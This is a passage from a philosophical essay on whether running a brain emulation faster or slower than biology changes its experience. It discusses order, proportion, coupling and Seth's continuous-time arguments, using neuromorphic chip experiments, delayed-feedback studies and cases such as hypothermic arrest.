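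Someone who holds the absolute-rate view can agree that slowing the whole universe would change nothing. If a rate compares one physical process with others, slowing them all equally changes no rate, and it is doubtful that "everything slowed down" describes a change at all. It follows that slowing a single brain would also change nothing only if its rate relative to the rest of the world is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

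Relativity makes a version of this slowdown physically possible. On a spaceship travelling at 99.999991% of the speed of light relative to Earth, everything takes about 2,400 times as long by Earth's clocks, and nobody thinks that the passengers would lose consciousness. But the ship's atomic clocks slow down along with the passengers' brains, so their neurons still run at the normal rate by those clocks, whereas a slow computer's neurons run slower than normal even by a clock beside the computer.

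### From unnoticeable to irrelevant

The modelled person's sense of pace depends on modelled cells that slow down with everything else. It is like a ruler that doubles in length whenever the room does, and so gives the same measurement even though the room has grown. We should therefore expect her not to notice a change, whether or not her experience has changed.

Perception also provides counterexamples to the rule that things we can't tell apart must be the same. In a long row of painted patches, we may be unable to tell any patch from its neighbour, even though the first is plainly redder than the last. Some neighbouring patches must still look slightly different, because if they all looked exactly alike, the first and last would too.

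Defenders of the order-only view can answer that experience is special. A room has a size whatever the ruler shows, but it is odd to suppose that what an experience is like for someone includes features she could never notice under any conditions. (The painted patches are not such a case, because comparing their ends reveals the difference.) This is a good answer to the question of what the experience is like, but a much weaker one to the other two questions. The clock duration changes whether or not she notices, and Mogensen denies that sameness from the inside settles how good or bad an experience is for her. As for whether there is any experience, a system without it would not notice the lack, so saying that she would notice no difference assumes that someone is still there to notice things in the slow run.

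### Too slow to be a mind

Many people feel that some systems are too slow to think. The usual example is the Chinese room, which Searle (1990) describes in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*. A man who knows no Chinese sits among baskets of Chinese symbols and follows a rule book for matching them. His replies convince Chinese speakers outside the room, but he understands none of the symbols, and Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

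The model of a square millimetre of cortex has about 960 million synaptic events per model second. One person working through them by hand at one per second would need about 30 years for each second of activity in this tiny patch of the brain.

Ned Block's alternative divides the work among the people of China, who communicate by radio and together control an artificial body. *The China Brain* quotes his reply to the objection that the system would be too slow. Block sees no contradiction in our meeting intelligent beings with whom we could communicate only through devices such as time-lapse photography. They would seem almost inanimate to us because of how we watch them.

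The feeling that such systems are too slow also depends on our own speed. If each person in Block's system took one second to do what a neuron does in a millisecond, the system would run at 1/1,000 of natural speed, which is faster than the K computer's run. A creature whose brain ran 1,000 times faster than ours could consider us too slow for the same reason.

Block and Searle both use their examples against functionalism, so they have reason to reject the complaint about speed, and both do. If slowness explained why the room and the population seem mindless, the examples would be no evidence about whether the right program is enough. A functionalist who blames the slowness can answer the examples, but only by giving up the claim that speed is irrelevant.

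Searle also imagined a gymnasium full of people acting as a neural network. The Churchlands calculate that a faithful version, with one person for each neuron and one for each connection, would need at least 100 trillion people, or the populations of over 10,000 Earths. If someone did build it, they think we should presume that this large, slow brain would think. However, they treat speed as evidence about design. By the 1980s, computers that sent signals about a million times faster than neurons were still slower than brains at recognising objects, which suggested to the Churchlands that brains work in a different way. Slowness of that kind comes from using the wrong method, a fault that a slow run of the right method would not have.

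### The luminous room

The Churchlands' best-known reply to Searle compares his room to a dark room in which a man waves a magnet. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic could have objected that a moving magnet produces such waves but the room stays dark, so electromagnetic forces alone cannot be light. Maxwell would have answered that the magnet moves about $10^{15}$ times too slowly. The Churchlands imagine the sceptic replying that frequency is irrelevant, since by Maxwell's own theory the room already contains everything essential to light. They conclude that we cannot learn what light or understanding is from the fact that a room seems to lack it.

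As an analogy for speed, the example supports the order-only view in one respect: it suggests that a very slow mind might be a real mind that we are badly placed to recognise. A magnet waved once a second produces waves about 300,000 kilometres long, while waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long, but both obey the same equations. The Churchlands say that the room really is full of luminance, but that it is too feeble for human eyes to see.

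But the room is dark, and the reason is an absolute rate. Electromagnetic waves deliver energy in packets of size

$$E = hf,$$

where $f$ is the frequency and $h$ is Planck's constant. A packet of visible light carries about 2 electronvolts, enough to change the shape of a pigment molecule in the eye. A packet from the hand-waved magnet carries about $4 \times 10^{-15}$ electronvolts, and no amount of patient waving will make it do the same thing. Slowing a physical process can take away one of its powers, even if the order and proportions of its events are perfectly preserved. If experience depended on a power like that, a slow enough brain would not have it.

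Searle rejects the analogy for a different reason. He argues that light has physical effects, whereas formal symbols can cause only the next step of the program. The analogy works if we consider the physics of the hardware instead, but then it no longer helps someone who thinks only the program matters. The dispute about speed depends on whether experience is more like a sum, which is the same however slowly it is worked out, or a wave, which is different if it is produced slowly. The luminous room can't show which.

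### Is order too easy to find?

At steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the modelled minute consists of 600,000 states. If someone printed each state on a numbered card and shuffled the cards, the numbers would still define the right order, but it is hard to believe that the pack would hear a horn. A separate catalogue could list the order instead of the numbers. A long enough catalogue could even replace the cards, by matching each state to some unrelated event, with the events scattered across centuries and galaxies. Greg Egan built his novel *Permutation City* (1994) around this idea, known as the dust theory. If experience requires only order, and anyone can impose that order afterwards, then minds of every kind exist everywhere.

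A closely related puzzle in philosophy comes from Hilary Putnam's argument that we can almost always map the physical states of a system to the states of a given computation. Campero and colleagues give the atoms in a rock and the changing shadow of a falling leaf as examples. A theory that treats such a mapping as enough for experience would imply that a rock has every experience, so it couldn't explain why brains have the ones they do.

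The obvious reply is that the states must be causally connected. In a working computer, each state produces the next, whereas the fifth card in the pack doesn't produce the sixth. The order is therefore a fact about the system and doesn't depend on anyone's catalogue. This requirement doesn't restrict speed, because a cause can come a microsecond or a century before its effect. Requiring the right proportions would also rule out many sets of scattered events, but someone could always search for a set that happens to have the right spacing.

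A causal connection also affects what would have happened if things had been different. A device that multiplies has to give the right answer for other inputs as well as for 3 × 3. But the catalogue of a single run doesn't record what the modelled person would have done if the horn had stayed silent. Putnam argued that even these unrealised possibilities can be mapped onto a rock if we can define its states however we like, so the causal reply needs a limit on what counts as a genuine state.

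Salom describes a harder case, in which the states actually occur one after another. His slow computer is a wooden head that writes X's and O's in the sand, putting each new state on a fresh row, which leaves a complete record. A simpler head then copies the record row by row. The copy has the right states in the right order, and could even have the right timing, but each row comes from the old record rather than from the row above. Salom uses a series of hybrid heads that gradually change from computing to copying to argue that both must produce the same experience. He finds it unbelievable that copying digits could be enough, and concludes that classical physics cannot account for consciousness. Requiring a minimum speed would not block this argument, because a fast electronic machine could also copy its own records.

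An order-only theorist could avoid this result by requiring causal connections between events, but that raises another problem. The computing head and the copying head leave identical marks in the sand, and they differ in whether a change to one row would have altered the next. Campero and colleagues report the objection that experience should depend on what a brain actually does, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. Anaesthetics, for example, presumably work by stopping activity that would otherwise have happened, and blocking neurons that were going to stay silent anyway should make no difference. The theorist has to explain why events that never happened matter to experience, or find a difference between computing and copying that does not depend on them.

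## The view that a mind must keep time with its body and surroundings

The recorded car horn would stay at full loudness even if the modelled person covered her ears, because nothing she does can affect the recording. In ordinary life, what we sense depends partly on what we have just done, and our limbs and surroundings respond at their own speed. On the coupling view, experience (or the cognition it needs) requires this exchange.

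### Timing as part of cognition

The coupling view owes much to the dynamical approach in cognitive science. In *The Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, Port (2002) describes a dynamical system as a set of quantities that influence one another and so change together in real time. Two systems are coupled when the timing of one affects the timing of the other. His example is dancing to music, where hearing follows the sound and the limbs follow both. Port and Tim van Gelder had argued in 1995 that models of thought as symbol manipulation are incomplete because they leave out real time. By this they meant partly that time is continuous and that the timing of events always matters to how a cognitive system works.

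One of the best-known dynamical models concerns people wagging both index fingers to a metronome. At low speeds, the fingers can either mirror each other or swing in parallel like windscreen wipers. Above a certain rate, the parallel pattern collapses and the fingers start to mirror each other. The model tracks $\phi$, the difference between the two fingers' positions in their cycles:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = -a\sin\phi - 2b\sin 2\phi$$

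The parallel pattern ($\phi = 180°$) is stable only while $b$ is more than a quarter of $a$, and the ratio $b/a$ falls as the metronome speeds up.

Here a change of rate alone changes what people do, but this doesn't support the absolute-rate view. If the brain, muscles, fingers and metronome all run $s$ times faster, $a$ and $b$ both become $s$ times larger, and their ratio stays the same. The collapse then comes at $s$ times the old rate by the clock, which is the same rate as before in model time.

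Weiskopf (2004), in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, defends symbolic models against van Gelder and Port. He sets out Zenon Pylyshyn's view that a particular act of thinking takes a certain time but a type of mental act has no duration. On this view, dividing 256 by 16 is the same mental act whether it takes a second or a microsecond. Even if every possible thinker took the same time, the duration would be a property of the machinery that does the division. This is convincing for arithmetic, but less so for dancing, where a step taken a second late is a mistake.

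The philosopher Andy Clark takes a middle position. In *The dynamical challenge*, he calls the dynamicists' criticisms exciting and important but urges care in handling them. In his 1998 paper *Time and Mind*, he traces the difficulty to webs of two-way causation, in which brain, body and world continuously change one another, but he doesn't think these webs rule out computational explanation. As Ritchie and Klein read him, timing matters a great deal to a physical computer, but only because it limits which abstract computations it can carry out.

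Ritchie and Klein go further, using the Atari 2600 version of Pac-Man to argue that timing can be part of a program's task. The console had no dedicated video memory, so the program had to supply the picture while the television was drawing it, one line every 63.6 microseconds. The program set the graphics for the left half of a line and then had to change them just before the beam reached the right half. Changing them too early or too late spoiled the picture. Ritchie and Klein deny that this timing is just another engineering requirement, like cost or appearance, since an ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, whereas a program that misses these deadlines has failed at its task.

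Ritchie and Klein describe this kind of computing as sensitive to absolute time, but the deadline comes from the television, because the program has to match the speed of its beam. If the television drew a line every 63.6 nanoseconds, a processor 1,000 times faster could draw the same maze on it, and the original processor would be too slow. They suggest that the brain could also be a computer with real-time deadlines, presumably set by things like falling objects, moving limbs and other people.

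### Dennett on slow intelligence

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, discusses *Flatland*, a novel about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. Nerve fibres in a flat brain couldn't cross over one another, but signals could take turns at junctions, as cars do at traffic lights. The brain could then have any pattern of connections, but it would be slower. Dennett thinks this slowness matters because a creature that can't work out what is happening soon enough to fend for itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex its brain is.

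He adds that only relative speed matters. In a universe where the important events unfolded 100 times slower, an intelligence could run 100 times slower and lose nothing, but it would be helpless if it then came to our universe.

Dennett also compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and built from beer cans and string. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world. He says we might for this reason call the fast machine "literally a mind" but not the slow one. He rejects the idea that some critical speed has a mysterious effect, since slowing the outside world would work just as well as speeding up the machine.

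He requires only that the machine be fast enough for its body, with no upper limit on its speed. A brain emulation running 1,000 times too fast could meet this requirement by waiting. Ritchie and Klein require that results come neither too early nor too late, although a fast computer can usually hold a result until the right moment.

### From cognition to experience

None of these arguments shows that a badly timed system would lack experience. Ritchie and Klein's argument is about explaining computation. Dennett says that consciousness raises serious problems and leaves them for another occasion. Port mentions Stephen Grossberg's theory that conscious recognition happens when signals resonate between sensory features and a stored category, but that resonance takes place inside the brain. Van Gelder turned to the experience of time in *Wooden Iron* (1996), which asks how we can hear a song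 as a whole if we are aware at each moment only of the part then playing. That problem would arise even for a listener who never moved.

Inferring "it feels nothing" from "it can't keep up" requires a further premise, and slow thinking in people gives some reason to doubt that premise. Dennett asks whether certain patients with Parkinson's disease are demented or have normal brains that run terribly slowly. Such slowness would be just as crippling as dementia, but it would be no reason to think that the patients had lost their experience.

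Enactivism is a family of views on which organisms bring about their minds by acting. Some enactivists make a claim about experience itself. In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë argued that seeing is a skilled activity. On their account, a person who sees a plate has a practical grasp of how its appearance would change if she stepped closer or to one side. If they are right, visual experience is something a person does over time with her eyes, body and surroundings, so a brain that went through the right states with nothing to explore might not be seeing at all.

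Their best evidence includes Paul Bach-y-Rita's work with blind volunteers, which began in the 1960s. His device turned a camera's image into a pattern of vibrations on the skin. Volunteers who controlled the camera came to perceive objects out in front of them, but those who couldn't control it felt only the vibrations. Movement therefore made a large difference to what the experience was like, but the passive volunteers still had an experience, so the result does not show that experience requires movement.

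Campero and colleagues warn that "enactivism" covers several objections to conscious computers. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment. In a chaotic system, tiny differences quickly grow large, and engineers design digital computers to suppress such effects. Other enactivists argue that only a living system can be conscious. Either requirement would rule out consciousness in a digital run at natural speed as well as in a fast one. Only the sensorimotor version gives speed a special role, because it requires movement and sensation to fit together in time.

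### A fast brain in an ordinary body

Suppose an emulation of a whole brain runs 1,000 times as fast as a biological brain and controls an ordinary human body. An arm movement that takes 200 milliseconds of clock time takes 200 seconds of model time, or more than three minutes. The heart beats about once every 17 minutes of model time. A model day lasts 86 seconds of clock time, enough for at most 432 such arm movements.

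Waiting is only part of the problem. Let $x$ be the distance between the hand and its target. The emulated person corrects errors at a rate $k$, but her information about the hand is always out of date by a delay $d$, which comes from the arm's muscles and nerves. A simple model of this is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-d)$$

The hand settles on the target only if $kd$ is less than $\pi/2$, about 1.57. With illustrative values of 3 per second for $k$ and 0.1 seconds for $d$, the product is 0.3, and the hand settles smoothly. Speeding up the brain multiplies $k$ but leaves the body's delay unchanged. The product passes the limit at a speed-up factor of just over 5, and at 1,000 it is 300. Above the limit, the emulated person keeps correcting errors she has already removed, so the hand swings further each time until the muscles reach their limits.

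She could avoid this by making corrections 1,000 times more gently, or by making one small correction and waiting a couple of minutes to see its effect, but either would mean acting at the body's pace.

An emulation that ran too slowly would have no such remedy. At 1/2,400 of biological speed, its body could topple and hit the floor before a single modelled neuron finished a spike.

### How much delay people tolerate

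Experiments with delayed feedback suggest how much timing mismatch a human brain can handle. In 2001 Douglas Cunningham, Vincent Billock and Brian Tsou had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft past obstacles while the screen lagged behind their hand movements by an extra fifth of a second. The volunteers did badly at first but improved with practice. When the experimenters removed the delay, performance got worse again, so the volunteers had adapted to the delay rather than merely becoming more careful.

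Chess Stetson, David Eagleman and colleagues found in 2006 that such adaptation can alter the apparent order of events. Their volunteers repeatedly pressed a key and saw a flash after a short delay. If a flash then came sooner than usual, they often reported that it had come before the key press, apparently because their brains had learned to treat the usual delay as no delay.

Some activities tolerate less delay. Bernard Lee reported in 1950 that fluent speakers stumble when they hear their own voices a fraction of a second late. When delays last a few seconds, people change their strategy. In the 1960s Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell studied operators of remote mechanical hands, who would move a little, stop, wait for the result and then move again, much as the fast emulation would have to.

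We can roughly convert these delays into speed-up factors. If a body takes 100 milliseconds to respond, a speed-up of 3 makes that 300 milliseconds of model time. The extra 200 milliseconds equals the delay that the aircraft volunteers learned to manage. A speed-up of 30 makes the delay three seconds, about what the operators of remote hands faced. A speed-up of 1,000 makes it 100 seconds, which is longer than a radio signal's round trip to the Moon but shorter than its round trip to Mars. People operate machines in both places by planning further ahead.

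Delay made these people clumsy but showed no sign of weakening their experience. The evidence is limited because each experiment delayed only one channel. The aircraft volunteers still breathed, sat upright and felt the mouse under their hands at the normal speed. A fixed delay is also milder than a mismatch of speed, which stretches every event as well as delaying it.

### Surroundings that keep up

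These problems disappear if the emulation's simulated body and street also run at 1,000 times natural speed. The body's delay falls from 100 milliseconds to 100 microseconds, so $kd$ returns to 0.3. The arm movement takes 200 microseconds by the clock and 200 milliseconds of model time. The emulated person could dance or talk with someone else emulated at the same speed.

A physical, human-sized body could not do this. A hand that covers half a metre in 200 microseconds has an average speed of 2,500 metres per second, about seven times the speed of sound. The forces needed grow with the square of the speed-up factor, so a thousandfold speed-up would need forces a million times larger than normal. The surroundings of a very fast brain have to be either simulated or made of things that naturally move fast. Researchers at Heidelberg University have tried both with BrainScaleS-2.

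Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence*, taught a prototype of the chip to play a simplified version of the video game Pong in which a wall replaced the opponent. The prototype had 32 neuron circuits with 32 synapses each. A digital processor on the same chip simulated the ball and paddle. The network received the ball's position along one axis, and the firing rates of its neurons determined where the paddle should go.

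The processor also ran the learning rule. Each attempt earned a reward $R$, from 0 if the network failed to aim under the ball up to 1 for perfect aim. The strength of each synapse then changed by

$$\Delta w \propto (R - \bar{R})\,e$$

where $\bar{R}$ is a running average of recent rewards and $e$ is a record, stored as a voltage in the synapse, of how closely the spikes on either side had coincided. Synapses that had been active together therefore grew stronger after a better than average result and weaker after a worse one.

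The network learned to follow the ball accurately. Random noise in the analog circuits helped by making the network try different paddle positions. Learning also compensated for the permanent differences between neuron circuits. An ordinary processor simulating the same network was at least ten times slower and used 106 millijoules per iteration, compared with 23 microjoules on the chip. The chip needed external input only for its initial settings. A network running at a thousand times biological speed can therefore act, receive the consequences and learn from them, provided that the game runs fast enough to match.

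In *Closing the loop*, Stradmann and Schemmel (2024) connected BrainScaleS-2 to a brushless electric motor, which turns only if something keeps switching the current between its coils at the right moments. A trained network of neuron circuits on the chip received signals from the motor's sensors and controlled the switching. At an illustrative speed of 100 turns a second, each turn would take 10 milliseconds, or 10 seconds of model time. Stradmann and Schemmel aim at tasks that need timing to the microsecond, which is a millisecond of model time, about the length of a spike. The network's speed is well suited to a machine like this, though it would be far too fast for a human arm.

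No account of experience counts either network as a candidate, and following a ball with 32 neurons is much simpler than crossing a street is for a person. But both experiments achieved the kind of exchange that the coupling view requires, at a speed no living brain could match.

### Whether the view requires any particular speed

If a matched virtual world is enough, the coupling view requires no absolute rate. It is then the proportion view applied to the brain, body and surroundings together.

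A defender of absolute rates could refuse to count simulated surroundings, but would then have to explain what those surroundings lack. If they lack living chemistry, so does an emulation running at natural speed with a simulated body, so the objection is not about speed. If they lack contact with real physical things, the chip that controlled the motor had such contact while running at 1,000 times biological speed. The defender could still require contact with things that move at a human pace, such as balls and other people. But keeping time can't require this in general, because the inhabitants of Dennett's slow universe keep time even though nothing there moves at a human pace.

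Requiring a live exchange makes experience depend on events that never happen. Suppose the emulated person spends half a minute in a responsive simulated street, and a technician then switches her input to a recording from an earlier, identical run. She does exactly what she did in that run, so the recording fits her movements and her modelled neurons behave just as they would have in the live street. Yet the coupling has ended, because the recording would not have changed if she had turned the other way. A strict coupling theorist has to say that her experience stopped at the switch, although the switch changed nothing in her brain. The order-only theorist faced the same difficulty, but over events inside the machine rather than in its surroundings.

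### Dreams, paralysis and isolated brain tissue

Dreams are the most familiar case of experience without much exchange. During REM sleep, when people have many of their most vivid dreams, the brainstem blocks most commands to the muscles and little of what reaches the senses affects the dream, so the dream's pace comes mostly from the brain. Stephen LaBerge asked people who knew they were dreaming to mark the start and end of a ten-second count with agreed eye movements, and their counts took about as long asleep as awake. However, Daniel Erlacher and Michael Schredl later found that dreamed squats took considerably longer than real ones.

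Paralysis removes movement but leaves the senses. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare while he was awake, and he reported that he had been conscious throughout.

Smith could hear his colleagues, and sleepers still breathe and move their eyes, so neither case is total isolation. Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, comes closer. Surgeons cut nearly all the connections between a diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain but leave its blood supply. Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked in 2020 whether such tissue could be an "island of awareness". In 2025 Michele Colombo, Massimini and colleagues reported that the isolated hemisphere shows slow electrical waves, like those of deep sleep, while the patient is awake. This doesn't clearly support the coupling view, because the operation also cuts off signals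 from below the cortex that normally keep it awake, and the loss of those signals alone could explain the waves.

Enactivists have several replies to the argument from dreams. Noë has suggested that dreams are less stable than waking perception because there is no world to hold them steady. That may well be true, but unstable dreams are still experiences. Another reply is that dreams depend on past coupling with the world, since people dream with skills they acquired by moving around while awake. This is plausible, but it no longer requires coupling during the experience itself. An emulation copied from an adult's brain would keep whatever traces the past had left in its connections, regardless of how fast it ran. If the history itself matters rather than the traces, a copy might lack it even at natural speed.

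Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli argue that a vat capable of keeping a brain alive and awake would have to do so much of the body's work that it would amount to a substitute body. Even a sleeping brain regulates the heart, breathing and blood chemistry, and receives signals back from all of them. Dreams and paralysis aren't counterexamples, because neither interrupts the brain's exchange with the heart and lungs. But the argument doesn't by itself set a speed, since a simulated heart that beat once a millisecond would keep time with a brain running 1,000 times faster than normal. To rule out such a fast brain, they would also need to claim that the chemistry of a living body must run at its usual rate.

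## The view that experience needs continuous physical time

An emulated body and its surroundings can stay synchronized with an emulated brain at any speed. If all of them are programs, someone can also stop them for a year and restart them without changing the results. Seth thinks this independence from time is a reason to doubt that any program could have experience. His objection applies as much to a digital run at biological real time as to one that is 1,000 times faster.

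### From sequence to flow

Seth makes the argument in a few paragraphs of his essay for the magazine *Noema*. We can set it out in six steps:

1. An algorithm fixes the order of its steps but not the time between them.
2. If computational functionalism is true, running the right algorithm is enough for experience.
3. The activity of a living brain is tied to continuous physical time, because living cells must constantly resist decay.
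4. Experience flows, rather than jumping from one state to the next.
5. The flow of experience depends on the continuous activity of the brain.
6. So an algorithm leaves out something that experience needs, and computational functionalism is false.

This version is a stronger claim than Seth's. He says only that a bare sequence of steps doesn't adequately capture our biology or our stream of consciousness, and he admits that he has no conclusive argument for biological naturalism.

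Step 1 is true by definition of Turing's kind of computation. Step 2 describes the view being criticized, and the argument works only if "algorithm" means the same thing there as in step 1. A functionalist who counts timing as part of the computation can therefore reject step 2.

Step 3 depends on a link between keeping a cell alive and sending signals. Left alone, a cell drifts towards disorder because, as Seth puts it, there are many more ways of being mush than of being alive. The cell avoids this by using fuel to rebuild its own parts and maintain its boundary, a process called autopoiesis. That ties the cell's upkeep to continuous time, but not yet its signals. Seth links signalling to upkeep by citing work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who concluded that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging by-products of metabolism. If that is right, a spike can both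 send a signal and help maintain the cell, at least in those neurons.

Step 4 is based on what experience is like. Most people would probably accept it for hearing a horn or watching a wave, although some researchers think perception is made of separate snapshots.

### Whether flow needs a continuous basis

Step 5 is the weakest, because it seems to assume that an experience must have the same form in time as the process that produces it. Things can represent smooth change without changing smoothly themselves. The sentence "the ball rolled down the hill" describes a continuous movement in separate letters. A program could store the ball's speed and direction along with its position, so that every state of the program would represent movement.

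In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described the reverse case, a woman who could no longer see movement after damage to both sides of her brain. Tea flowing from a pot looked frozen to her, and people in a room were suddenly in new places. Her neurons still worked in continuous time, so continuous activity is not enough to make visual experience flow. It might still be necessary, but a defender of step 5 would need a reason to think so other than the resemblance between a flowing experience and a flowing process.

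Seth suggests a different source of flow in a footnote. The philosopher Edmund Husserl held that each moment of experience includes a sense of what has just happened and what is about to happen. Seth thinks this may come from the brain's predictions, which extend over time. (Predictions are central to his whole account of consciousness. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, supports biological naturalism but thinks this part is probably a wrong turn.)

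A program can also make predictions that extend over time. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) similarly argues that although chatbots based on language models produce text in separate steps, nothing in their structure rules out an awareness of the immediate past and future. Seth could reply that prediction in a brain is a continuous physical process by which a living thing keeps itself alive, and that an algorithm only approximates it. That may be so, but the argument would then rest on life rather than on the flow of experience.

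### Fine timing and mortal computation

In his journal article, Seth also argues that if experience depended on the exact intervals between events in the brain, it would depend on something that Turing's kind of computation leaves out. He lists fine-grained timing, electromagnetic fields and neurotransmitters that drift freely through brain tissue as things that could be part of what a brain does without being part of any algorithm. This position is called non-computational functionalism.

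Suppose two modelled neurons fire 0.7 milliseconds apart, and every signal in the network takes at least a millisecond to arrive. A digital simulator can then calculate that millisecond separately for each neuron, on different processors. One processor may calculate the later spike an hour before the other calculates the earlier one. The program stores the correct interval as a number, but no two events in the machine are 0.7 milliseconds apart. A functionalist can answer that the number is enough, since everything later in the run depends on it. Seth would compare this to a simulated rainstorm, which has numbers for rainfall but doesn't make anything wet.

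An analog chip has real intervals, but a fast chip can make them all shorter than a brain's by the same factor. If their relative lengths are what matters, fine timing supports the proportion view and gives no reason to prefer the brain's own speed.

Seth's other argument from the hardware uses computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can outlast any machine that runs it. This requires every machine to keep its 1s as 1s and its 0s as 0s, and the constant correction takes energy. A mortal computation would save that energy by exploiting the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, and would be lost with that hardware. Seth argues that brains use too little energy to be running immortal software, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal and inseparable from the tissue that performs them.

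Adrian Thompson produced something similar by accident in the 1990s, when he configured FPGAs with a trial-and-error method modelled on evolution. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components were relative to the chip's power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures.

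The energy argument is a good reason to expect brains to be hard to copy. It doesn't show that a wasteful digital copy would lack experience, since a process can use more energy and still do the same thing. A mortal computation also doesn't have to be slow. The Pong network on BrainScaleS-2 ran 1,000 times faster than biology, even though what it learned was partly specific to one chip's circuits.

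### Three machines

Suppose a simulator advances its network in steps of one model millisecond, and each step takes exactly one millisecond of real time. *How deep the machine learning can be* (2020) explains that without regular synchronisation, some neurons would receive signals from the future. The simulator treats all events within a step as simultaneous, even though a millisecond contains a million cycles of a typical one-nanosecond processor clock.

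This machine always runs at biological real time, but it would produce the same results on a different schedule. Seth's argument therefore counts against the machine having experience.

The same program could run at a steady pace or, on a shared computer, at an irregular one. The difference would matter on the proportion view, but Seth's argument applies equally to both runs, because they carry out the same sequence of steps and the time between steps is incidental in both.

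In an analog chip running 1,000 times faster than biology, voltages change continuously, and the time between events affects what happens next. In a circuit with a time constant of 10 microseconds, only about 14% of a signal's effect on the voltage remains after 20 microseconds. If a second signal arrives then, the circuit may not fire, but it may fire if the two signals arrive together. The order of the signals alone therefore doesn't determine the result. Some parts of the chip are digital, including the wiring that carries its spikes, so someone who demanded continuity everywhere could still object, but spikes in a brain are also all-or-nothing events. The argument from sequence doesn't clearly count against this chip, and the chip's speed doesn't strengthen the argument, because a process can be continuous at any rate.

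On Seth's view, if the chip lacks experience, the reason must be that it has no metabolism. It consumes power but doesn't rebuild its transistors or maintain its own boundary. Seth distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the claim that experience depends on the material. On the weaker version, experience requires functions such as continuous change and fine timing, which some non-living material might also be able to perform. The chip might meet this requirement. On the stronger version, experience requires properties of living material itself, so the chip would not qualify.

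Seth leans towards the stronger version, and the title of his reply to commentators, *The Stuff Matters*, has the same emphasis. But he accepts that he could be wrong. In the *Noema* essay, he allows that analog or neuromorphic machines (those with brain-like hardware) might be capable of consciousness even if ordinary digital computers are not.

Like continuity, the need to resist decay doesn't by itself set a definite speed. A living system has to replace its parts at least as fast as they wear out, but this sets a minimum rate only for repair, not for neural activity. A synthetic organism whose parts wore out 1,000 times faster than ours could meet the requirement by replacing them 1,000 times faster. Decay sets a definite speed only if life has to use particular chemicals, and Seth doesn't think it does, since he leaves room for conscious life that isn't based on carbon.

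### A pause of 1,000 years

Suppose that Shiller's 1,000-year pause comes one second into the two-second car horn, on a machine that otherwise runs at biological real time.

On the order-only view, the modelled person still hears an ordinary two-second horn. It is less clear what she experiences during the pause. If a state produces experience for as long as it lasts, she experiences one moment of the horn for 1,000 years and cannot notice. If only the change from one state to the next produces experience, she feels nothing until the machine restarts. The second answer is much easier to believe, but it implies that experience depends on the transitions between states and not on the states alone.

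A computer that holds its state in ordinary memory remains slightly active during the pause. The memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks, so the machine has to refresh it about every 64 milliseconds, or about 500 billion times over 1,000 years. The engineers could avoid this by printing the state on paper and switching everything off. An order-only theorist has no reason to treat the two kinds of pause differently, since neither adds a step to the computation.

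A proportion theorist can't call the horn ordinary, because the pause is about 16 billion times as long as the horn. She could say that the modelled person has two separate one-second experiences, or one experience so stretched that it is unrecognizable.

Shiller also describes a computer that ticks once in a millennium, and asks whether its experiences would be periodic. An ordinary processor, too, spends part of each clock cycle waiting for the next tick. If waiting produces gaps in experience, an ordinary processor's experience would have perhaps a billion gaps every second.

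A system that can stop for 1,000 years and carry on as if nothing had happened is not tied to physical time in the way a living brain is. Seth's argument suggests that such a system had no experience even before it was paused.

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* also contrasts language models with living things. Pausing a chatbot between two words of an answer doesn't change the words that follow. A cook or a child catching a ball can't be paused in the same way, and if they could, the pan would still boil over and the ball would still drop. The paper also considers whether people might one day call language models conscious but refuse to apply ideas about the timing of experience to them. Shiller's question would then have no answer. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it is hard to make sense of for the modelled person, because part of what she hears is that the horn goes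 on for a while.

### Brains that fall silent

People with absence epilepsy sometimes stop mid-sentence, stare for about ten seconds and then carry on, often unaware that anything has happened. This fits the view that a paused subject would feel nothing during the pause. But brain activity continues throughout the seizure, with neurons firing in strong, abnormal rhythms.

Heart surgery comes closer to stopping brain activity completely. To repair the aorta, the body's largest artery, surgeons sometimes have to halt the patient's circulation. They first cool the patient, because cold tissue needs much less oxygen. In 2001 Mark Stecker and colleagues reported on the brain waves of 109 patients during this procedure, called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. Detectable electrical activity stopped at about 18°C on average, though the temperature varied widely between patients. Surgeons can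 then stop the circulation for around half an hour with a fairly low risk of brain damage. The brain's activity returns as the patient warms, and most patients wake with their memories and personalities intact.

These patients show that experience can return after a period with no detectable activity in the cortex, but not what would happen to an experience that was stopped halfway. The anaesthetic makes them unconscious before the cooling begins, and their brain activity dies away as they cool, whereas a paused computer keeps its exact state. Their memories survive in the connections between brain cells, but the activity that later starts up in those connections is new, so a patient doesn't wake up and hear the rest of a sound that began before the operation.

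The time limit supports Seth's point about decay. Cold slows the cells' chemistry but doesn't stop it, and a brain left too long without fresh blood will die. But further cooling can remove the limit. Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported in 2015 that roundworms trained to respond to a smell still remembered it after being preserved in a glass-like frozen state and revived. Hardly anything happened in the worms' cells while they were frozen.

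Step 3 is therefore too strong if it means that a living thing must resist decay at every moment to survive. Seth could instead claim that it must do so at every moment when it is having an experience. These cases are not counterexamples to this weaker claim, since there is no reason to think a frozen worm feels anything. But they don't support it either, because everything else an active brain does also stops in the frozen worm, so the claim needs independent support.

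### Whether these properties belong only to life

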